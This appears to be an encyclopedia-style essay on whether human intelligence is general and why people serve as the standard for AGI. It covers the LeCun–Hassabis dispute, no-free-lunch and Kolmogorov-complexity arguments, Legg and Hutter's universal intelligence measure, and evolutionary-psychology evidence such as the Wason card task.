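# Is human intelligence general? The human standard behind artificial general intelligence

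## What does "general intelligence" mean, and why are people its standard?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, but nearly all compare the machine with people, because researchers take people to be the only known example of general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, a founder of modern neural-network research, and François Chollet, who built a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, argue that human thinking is specialised for the conditions in which it evolved. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, think it is general in the sense that matters. If LeCun and Chollet are right, tests that score machines against people may measure the wrong thing, and AI may not have to pass through a "human level" stage.

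The dispute is partly factual and partly about what "general intelligence" means. The term has at least four meanings in the literature, and people count as general under only some of them.

### Four meanings of "general"

In its plainest sense, general intelligence is the ability to do many kinds of task. It can also mean the ability to learn many kinds of task. Something can have one ability without the other. A phone with five hundred apps does a great deal but learned almost none of it, while a newborn child, who can do almost nothing, can learn most of what the adults around it do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they refer to doing tasks or learning them, and by scope: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important part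 of what people can do.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" differently, to mean the g factor, the statistical factor common to people's scores on different mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the standard classification of human mental abilities, g is at the top, above broad abilities such as memory and reasoning, with dozens of narrow ones below those (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, 2025). But g describes how people differ, so a species of identical individuals would have no g factor, however much each of them could do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using this literature, although psychologists already had a definition.

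Universal intelligence, the most demanding of the four, means success across all computable environments, which are worlds whose rules a computer could in principle simulate. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalised this ideal in 2007. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Legg and Hutter preferred the word "universal" because human intelligence was "far too limited" a model. Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence.

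Judgments of general intelligence differ for Deep Blue (the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997), a crow and an ordinary adult.

| Meaning of "general" | Deep Blue | Crow | Adult person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does many kinds of task | No, one game only | Yes, within a crow's life: flying, foraging, hiding food, watching rivals | Yes |
| Can learn many kinds of task | No, its engineers fixed the task | To a degree: new foods, places, enemies | Yes, over a much wider range |
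| Has a high g factor | The question does not apply to a lone program | Only tests on many crows could tell | Depends on the person, and only relative to other people |
| Succeeds in all computable environments | No | No | No |

A crow can clearly do more kinds of things than Deep Blue, and it can fly, which people can't do unaided, but whether that makes it "general" depends on where someone draws the line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) treats general intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, because there are endless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against each other.

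Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts a similar thought into a formula. Write μ for a mix of tasks, A for a mind, and B for the time, memory and other resources the mind may use. Its generality is then

G(A; B) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from μ,

where Π is the mind's score on a single task. Nothing in the formula supplies μ. If the tasks come from tournament chess, Deep Blue beats the adult. If they come from a winter wood, the crow probably does too, and if they come from the daily life of a town the adult wins easily. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI with no stated mix of tasks are "not false but undefined".

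To make people the standard is, in effect, to choose μ. AI researchers have made that choice in several different ways since the 1950s.

### How people became the standard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) writes that when the field began, "the clear inspiration was human level performance and human level intelligence". One early program, the General Problem Solver, had "general" in its name. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon created it in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it. The program used means–ends analysis, in which it compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a step that would reduce it. This strategy was kept separate from the facts of any particular problem, so the program could apply it to many problems.

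The makers of the General Problem Solver took its method from people. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how a problem solver performs and explain which processes and mechanisms produce the performance, so the program served psychology as well as engineering. It could in principle handle problems that someone had already written out in formal logic, with hypotheses at one end and desired conclusions at the other. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* gives proofs in logic and Euclidean geometry as the prime examples. This range is far narrower than the range of problems a person handles in a day, though wider than that of a program built for one puzzle.

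The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came forty years later, in the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for machines that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any industrial or military role that would otherwise need "a human intelligence". Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. This definition compares machines with people by the brain's complexity and speed and by the work people do, but it doesn't require the machines to copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud thought they would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence" rather than stopping at it.

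Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term caught on through a later book. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and says that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the g factor but was less happy with the word "general", because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

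The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from that book requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new problems unknown to the system at its creation. It doesn't mention people. The human comparison came from a looser description that Legg and Goertzel also popularised, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report Goertzel's explanation that AGI is an abstract notion with no intrinsic tie to human beings, and that researchers use the human level because a concrete target makes evaluation easier.

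Later definitions borrow different things from people, and the differences are large.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition borrows its standard from the labour market, since tasks count if they have economic value. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value.

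Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a scheme that rates AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison group is literate adults. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The scheme rates breadth separately, as narrow or general, and classes Deep Blue as virtuoso and narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could attempt so many tasks. Since the scheme separates breadth from performance, Morris and colleagues could reply that breadth without reliable performance falls short. But it has only two categories for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades generality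 in levels, of which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, counts five.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition most heavily on humans. It says AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it divides those abilities into ten broad components derived from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the score. The standard is one educated person, not the combined expertise of all educated people, and it leaves out physical skills. The paper starts from humans because they are, in its words, "the only existing example of general intelligence".

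These texts use different human standards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the well-educated adult as an at least precise standard, since testers can check a machine against population norms. Burnell and colleagues want the standard to be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine to outdo "the smartest humans" in every cognitive skill. A machine could match well-educated adults years before it met that requirement. Majumdar calls "human-level" a "sociological comparison", which seems fair, but such a comparison can still be useful to anyone who wants to know which jobs a machine could take over.

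A few definitions put learning first. In 2015, the roboticist Murray Shanahan wrote of AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, which still makes the human range the standard.

### Is the standard circular?

Anthropocentrism means treating human abilities, tasks or ways of thinking as the measure for all minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes are not the standard for AGI, given that apes presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling". The two also point out that people cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that people would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea.

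Goldfeder and colleagues argue that two claims about human generality rest on faulty logic: that an educated person can do a wide range of things, from planning to fine motor skills, and that human intelligence can specialise in any given task, whether medicine or plumbing. Both, they say, depend on "circularly defining generality in human terms, and then asserting humanity as its paradigm". In Majumdar's notation, this means filling μ with the things people do, measuring people on it, and concluding from their high score that people are general. The same procedure would work for any animal, and would make the bat the model of general intelligence if μ were filled with catching moths in the dark.

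They also argue that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". A species is adapted to an evolutionary niche, which consists of physical and social conditions and the problems they posed. A learner also has priors, which are assumptions about the world that it brings to a task before it sees any data, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other. Priors that suit the niche make its problems feel easy. On this view, people have spent their lives among such problems and mistaken them for problems in general.

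People are a paradigm case of general intelligence, not its definition. Biologists have learned about life only from examples on Earth, but they do not define life as whatever lives on Earth, and they can sensibly ask whether life elsewhere would use DNA. In the same way, someone can point to people to explain what "general" means, then state the idea without mentioning them, as Goertzel's book did, and check how well people fit it. They might have fit it badly. If people could do only the few things they do by instinct, nobody would have picked them as the example. But they design skyscrapers and worked out the theory of relativity, and no one is born able to do either. The comparison with Deep Blue does not depend on the choice of measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who oppose the human standard, grant that chess machines are narrow compared with people "by almost any plausible metric of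 narrowness".

The reply has two limits. First, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures abilities drawn from a century of testing people, so an educated adult should do well on it, and that result is not evidence that people are general. Second, comparing people with Deep Blue is easy, but how they rank against a mind that is much better at some things and much worse at others may well depend on how the abilities are weighted.

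Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that human adaptability is limited also has a weakness. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, plays far worse than an ordinary modern chess program. This is true, but it concerns how well people play, whereas generality concerns how many different things they can learn to do. They grant that people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize", but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Carlsen's mastery of chess counts against that restriction, because the game is only about fifteen hundred years old, too young to have done much to shape the human brain.

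## Do mathematical arguments show that no mind can be general?

In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode from 15 December, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He complained that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He called brains "extremely general". He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in whatever it is trying to learn, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains come close to that.

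LeCun had said on the podcast that people are weak at chess because they can't hold enough of the possible continuations in memory. Hassabis was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He expects machines to match people in every domain eventually, and in *Learning Abstractions* by LeCun and Manyika (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". But the disagreement is also mathematical. In their reply to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither universal intelligence nor the kind Hassabis described, because a real brain has finite time, memory and attention and can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions.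 LeCun was already making this mathematical claim in 2019.

### The scrambled optic nerve

In a 2019 interview on the *AI Podcast*, Yann LeCun began with a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye towards the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts one optic nerve and inserts a device that rearranges the fibres in a fixed random order, so that each point of the image arrives at a new place in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. The device destroys no information, since anyone who knew the order could reverse it. Yet LeCun sees "no way in hell" that the cortex would learn to see as well as it normally does, even after an operation in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in the world tend to belong to the same object. After the shuffle, those points would reach neurons with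 no connections to each other.

This is an example of a prior. A simple neural network in which every unit receives every input has no such prior, so it would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled pictures. It would also need many more ordinary pictures to learn from than a network with local wiring, which is why LeCun built local wiring into the image-recognition networks that made him famous.

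The example's implications for people are less clear. LeCun was predicting the result of an operation that nobody had performed, and experiments on rewired and disturbed senses are a better guide to how far a brain can adjust. His prediction also concerns only the visual cortex working alone. Even if the visual cortex never adjusted, an engineer could work out the original arrangement from recordings of the nerve, because fibres that carry neighbouring points would still tend to fire together after the shuffle. The engineer could then build a second device to reverse it.

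### Counting functions

LeCun's other argument in the interview is based on counting yes-or-no functions. A yes-or-no function assigns "yes" or "no" to each possible pattern of inputs, such as "yes" to every picture that contains a face and "no" to all the rest.

With one input, a single fibre that is either on or off, there are two patterns and four functions: always yes, always no, the same as the input, and the opposite of the input. Two inputs make four patterns. Each pattern can have either answer, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Three inputs make eight patterns and 256 functions. Each further input doubles the number of patterns and squares the number of functions, so n inputs allow 2^(2^n) functions. For ten inputs, the number of functions has 309 digits.

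For the million fibres of the optic nerve, the total is 2^(2^1,000,000), whose exponent has 301,030 digits. In the interview, LeCun gave the number as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.

A brain can represent very few of these functions. A memory of S bits has 2^S possible states, and each state can stand for at most one function, so it can represent at most 2^S functions. Suppose a brain stores 10^16 bits. Storing an arbitrary function takes one bit for each input pattern, so the brain could store any function of 53 inputs, but not every function of 54. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

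The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite machine. The observable universc contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A computer that stored one bit on each of them could hold any rule for sorting black-and-white pictures 16 dots wide and 16 high, but not for pictures 17 by 17. By this measure a crow, Deep Blue, a person and any AI anyone ever builds all score practically zero. LeCun accepts this, and told Manyika that "there can never be a completely general intelligence". But if everything is specialised, the word no longer distinguishes a chess computer from the person who programmed it, and people usually mean that kind of difference when they call one thing more general than another.

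Nearly all of the missing functions have no pattern. Fewer than one function in five hundred has a description even ten bits shorter than the complete list of its answers, because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions. A typical missing function is like one made by tossing a coin for every possible picture. Even a better brain could learn it only by seeing each picture and memorising the answer.

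LeCun replies that people call things patternless when they can't perceive the pattern. His example is a gas. Physicists describe it with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and call the energy in the unknown motions of its molecules "heat". He says there might be some very strong structure in those motions that people are "just not wired to perceive". He also told Manyika that under any measure of complexity, almost everything counts as random and only a few things count as simple.

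This seems half right. Mathematicians measure how patterned something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, but a program in one language also runs in another with a translator added, and the same translator works for every program. Switching languages therefore changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, so a long sequence with a very strong pattern in one language has a strong pattern in the other too. Finding the pattern may still be hopelessly difficult, so LeCun could be partly right. But people aren't wired to perceive molecules either, and nineteenth-century physicists still worked out a good deal about how they move.

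### No free lunch

Chollet and LeCun both also appeal to the no free lunch theorem. In a 2017 essay against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that "we know this for a fact" from the theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published its best-known version in 1997. For any two search methods a and b,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

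Here f runs over every possible problem of a given size, m is the number of different solutions the method has tried, d is the record of how good those solutions were, and P is the probability of getting that record. Summed over all problems, any given record is equally likely with either method, even if one of them is random search.

The same thing happens with learning from examples, as a case with three mushrooms shows. Mushrooms A, B and C are each either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible labellings. Two foragers learn the labels of A and B and have to guess the label of C. One guesses that C is like B, and the other guesses the opposite.

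| A | B | C | "C is like B" | "C is unlike B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| edible | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
| edible | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | edible | right | wrong |
| poisonous | edible | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | edible | wrong | right |
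| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each forager is right in four of the eight labellings, and so is anyone using any other rule. The labellings come in pairs that agree on A and B and differ only on C. A forager who has seen only A and B must make the same guess about C for both labellings in a pair, and is right for one of them.

In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, which follows from the same reasoning. With a thousand mushrooms left to guess, any particular rule gets at least 600 right in fewer than one in a billion of the possible labellings.

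But the result depends on counting every labelling equally, which is a strange assumption about the world. It means the mushrooms already tasted carry no information about the next one. After a thousand edible mushrooms in a row, the chance that the next one is edible would still be half. Learning from experience would be useless in such a world, for people and everything else. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

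Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem more carefully, to argue that definitions of AGI that cover anything computable are infeasible. They may well be right, but their objection applies to universal intelligence, which is not what Hassabis was defending.

### Some rules are more general than others

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He compares ways of predicting a sequence of heads and tails.

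The simplest method is to give heads a probability of 0.73 before every flip. This is the best possible prediction if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but it stays the same even if the coin lands heads at a different rate.

Laplace's rule of succession uses the flips so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule's estimate is one half. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate reaches about three quarters within a dozen flips or so and is close to 73% after a couple of hundred. The rule works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

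A person can also notice the order of the flips. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person can soon predict the next result.

Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the far end. This theoretical method considers every program that could have produced a given sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. It can learn any sequence that a short program generates, but no real computer can carry it out.

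The order is clear if each method has to call the likelier side before every flip. These are roughly the percentages of correct calls over a long run.

| Sequence | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule | Attentive person | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | 7 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 33 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
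| Binary digits of pi, heads for 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No method in the table ever does worse than the one to its left. The no free lunch theorem still holds, because other sequences break every pattern as soon as someone notices it, and a person would do badly on those. Yudkowsky admits this, writing that "the human stops working" in a universe where the charge of the next electron had nothing to do with the charge of the last one. But he doesn't think that matters to anyone who lives in this universe. People have walked on the Moon, which is unlike anywhere they evolved, but the past is still a guide to the future there.

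He argues convincingly for his main point, that some learners are more general than others in a world with regularities and that no theorem forbids this. His argument is weaker on how general people are. A single repeating pattern shows that they are more general than Laplace's rule, which is a very low bar, and the digits of pi show how far an unaided person falls short of Solomonoff induction. The narrow rule also has an advantage. Someone who starts with the right answer predicts better for the first few flips, and if an animal's survival depends on those flips, natural selection would favor animals born with the answer.

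As evidence that people are specialised, Chollet had argued in the same essay that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus probably couldn't learn to control it. Yudkowsky replies that this could be true in two ways. The brain's control of movement might be like the method that always estimates 0.73 and can never learn anything else, or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails counted in advance. That rule also has a strong prior and starts at 0.73, but with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time its estimate falls to about 0.13 after a thousand flips and below 0.08 after ten thousand. Only experiments can show whether the brain's prior is fixed or can change with experience, and the same is true of LeCun's optic nerve example.

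### A score for every possible mind

Majumdar's formula for generality needs a mix of tasks, and people are the usual source of one. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes a mix that makes no reference to them. Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. With A for the agent and e for an environment, the score is

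Υ(A) = Σ_e 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. V(A, e) is the total reward that A can expect in e. K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of e, so each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people say that 10 comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions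 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Because the weights are unequal, the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply, and agents can differ in their scores. Deep Blue scores badly because chess takes a fairly long program to specify, so brilliance at it adds little, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, picks the best one nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, scores highest. It combines Solomonoff induction with perfect planning, and no computer could run it.

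They write that much of the human brain is set up to process information from the human senses, "and thus is quite specialised", and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, or even as high. Their doubt gives LeCun unexpected support, since Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Nobody can settle the question by calculation, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximation and acknowledged that a practical test would not be straightforward to build.

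A high score might not be much use on Earth anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. It would start with no information about roads, while Google's driving system starts with a lot, even though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

The choice of programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, poses a deeper problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that this choice matters little for prediction, because changing the machine alters the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. They then prove that there is no similar guarantee for intelligence scores.

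In one short proof, they take AIXI, built for a particular reference machine, and identify its first action. They then design an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever. Finally, they choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On the new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for every agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it is almost the most intelligent agent possible.

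Evidence gradually corrects a predictor's bad prior, because the predictor sees what happens next whether or not it guessed right. An agent, however, only sees the results of the actions it takes. If it expects any departure from routine to lead to hell, it never departs from routine and so never learns that it was wrong.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". That is true of the formula as it stands, but their proofs use contrived machines, which they themselves call unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already warned that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 and found that his method had no solution. Deep Blue would probably stay near the bottom on any machine that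 an engineer would think of using. A person and a given AI system would be much closer, and which one ranked higher could easily depend on the choice of machine.

### What this leaves of the dispute

Heaven and hell environments also give a simple proof that no agent can succeed everywhere. For every environment where one first action leads to heaven and all others lead to hell, there is another where the outcomes are swapped. Both are computable, and no agent can do well in both, however much memory it has. LeCun is therefore right that a completely general intelligence cannot exist. Hassabis had conceded most of this when he accepted that finite systems must specialise.

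They still disagree about which regularities people can learn. A world with stable physical laws contains far more of them than human ancestors had to deal with, from the orbits of planets to the behaviour of semiconductors. It is fair to call human learning "specialised" if it works well only on problems like those hunter-gatherers faced, and "general" if it can pick up most of what a lawful world contains, even though people can represent almost none of the 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. The answer depends on what evolution built into the brain and how far people can learn beyond it, and no theorem covers either question.

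## Did evolution build one general problem-solver or many special ones?

A mental mechanism is domain-specific if it works on only one kind of problem, and domain-general if it works on many. Disgust at rotten meat is an extreme example of a domain-specific mechanism, while the ability to link any two events that keep happening together is domain-general. People have some of both, but psychologists have argued since the 1980s about the proportions and whether the domain-general part is significant. If nearly everything in the mind is domain-specific, biology seems to support LeCun and Chollet.

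### The argument for specialists

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who founded the best-known school of evolutionary psychology, make the fullest case for a mind of specialists. In *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), they start from the fact that natural selection has no foresight. It keeps designs that helped past generations reproduce, and for most of human history those generations were hunter-gatherers. When two problems need different solutions, two specialized mechanisms usually work better than one compromise. Vervet monkeys, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. With a single call, a monkey wouldn't know whether to climb a tree to escape a leopard, dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, or stand up and search the grass for a snake.

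They also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could never have survived. It would have to learn by trial and error, but what counts as an error changes from one part of life to another. Avoiding sex with relatives helps a person's genes spread, but refusing to help relatives hinders that spread, so a lesson about relatives learned in one area would be wrong in the other.

Some lessons are impossible to learn in one lifetime. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

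C < r × B

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related (½ for full siblings). Suppose a woman can help her brother at a cost of two future children to herself and a gain of three to him. Half of three is 1.5, which is less than two, so selection favours refusing. But it also favours a brother who presses her to help, because he gains three and her loss counts only half for him. Their mother, equally related to both, should take his side. The woman will never see the effect on later generations, and her family has reason to teach her the wrong rule.

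A mind with no built-in sense of what matters would also have to consider every possible plan, and there are too many. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans.

These arguments work against a mind with nothing built in, but they are much weaker against a general learner with several built-in drives. The same learning system could use hunger, pain and disgust to recognise failure in different parts of life, and most of Cosmides and Tooby's best examples are about what people want, not how they reason. The ten billion plans are a problem only for a learner with no assumptions, and Laplace's rule shows that weak assumptions can be enough. Cosmides and Tooby concede that some mechanisms may be general, provided that specialised ones surround them.

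Cosmides and Tooby also wrote in 1994 that it was difficult to imagine a general system solving any of the problems hunter-gatherers faced. This is easier to imagine now that engineers use much the same kind of neural network to recognise objects and to learn languages, two abilities on their list of evolved specialisations. However, these networks need far more examples than a child gets, so built-in knowledge may still explain why children learn so fast.

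The philosopher Jerry Fodor divided the mind differently in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the book that started the modern debate. He thought that perception and language depend on modules, which are fast, automatic and unable to use the rest of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. But when a person decides what to believe, anything they know might be relevant. A juror who knows about tides can use that knowledge to doubt an alibi. On Fodor's account, people think with a general ability even though they see with specialised ones, which is roughly what Hassabis needs. But Fodor also thought that nobody had any idea how the general part worked.

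Cosmides thought that reasoning was specialised too, and tested the idea with a card puzzle.

### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 doesn't matter, because the rule allows even numbers behind consonants. Only five of the first 128 students to try the task got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. Almost half chose A and 4, and a third chose only A.

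People do much better at some versions. If the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the under-age customer. One explanation is that they know the rule from experience. Cosmides proposed instead that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its condition.

To separate the two explanations, Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, made up rules that nobody could have met before, such as one that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Some students read a story in which cassava root was a rationed benefit and a man needed the tattoo to get it. Others read a story in which the rule described who ate what, perhaps because men with tattoos lived in a different place. Each experiment had 24 Harvard students. The table gives the percentages who chose the two correct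 cards.

| Type of rule | Exchange was a tribal law | Exchange was a private bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, about a social exchange | 75 | 71 |
| Familiar, but only descriptive | 46 | 38 |
| Abstract, about letters and numbers | 25 | 29 |
| Unfamiliar and only descriptive | 21 | 25 |

Cosmides then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logically, the cards to check are the man with the tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava. Only one of 48 students chose that pair for rules reversed in this way. In the two experiments, 67% and 75% instead chose the man without a tattoo and the man eating cassava, the cards that could reveal a cheat.

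So the exchange stories weren't simply making students more logical. But the students may not have needed a cheater detector either. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, got equally good results without cheaters. In their view, people work out what the rule is meant to convey and check the cards that bear on that, without reasoning much about the cards. A rule about vowels and even numbers suggests that there are cards with both, so people turn over the vowel and the even number. If a rule sounds like a denial, they look for whatever it denies, which leads them to the right cards.

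In one experiment, French students played a journalist in a small free-market country whose prince declared that everyone of working age has a job. This sounds like a denial of unemployment, and 70% correctly chose to check the cards for the 32-year-old and the person without a job. When the prince instead remarked that everyone over 65 is without a job, only 25% chose the right cards, though the rest of the story was almost identical. Three other experiments found similar gaps in correct answers, with 78% against 26%, 65% against 16%, and 57% against 5%. The last used only letters and numbers, printed by a machine that had been making mistakes.

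Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, replied with an experiment that kept the rule the same. The rule was that only children who lived in a certain town could go to its excellent school, and participants had to check the work of volunteers who assigned the places. When the volunteers meant to break the rule, could easily break it, and had children who would benefit, 64% of participants chose the right cards. When only two of these conditions held, 46% did, and when one or none held, 26% did. Cosmides and colleagues point out that assigning a place wrongly by honest mistake costs taxpayers just as much as doing it deliberately.

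This is good evidence that suspicion of cheating affects the answers. But a story about scheming parents also gives readers more reason to look for violations, and it is hard to change their suspicion without also changing that. Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, produced either the usual mistake or the correct answer with the same rule by changing what made the rule relevant. Sperber and Girotto, in *Use or misuse of the selection task?*, conclude that the puzzle mostly measures how people understand the question, so it is a poor test of whether they have a cheater detector.

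*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that language models' success at such puzzles also depends on the subject matter. These models did not evolve to catch cheats, so the result shows that learning alone can produce this pattern, although they may have picked it up from the human writing they learned from.

Whoever is right about cheaters, people don't automatically apply the same logic to every subject, but they can learn to. The French students who solved an easy version first did better on the abstract one than those who took the two in the opposite order. Most readers who followed the explanation of the 7 could probably solve the next such puzzle.

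### Could evolution favour a general ability?

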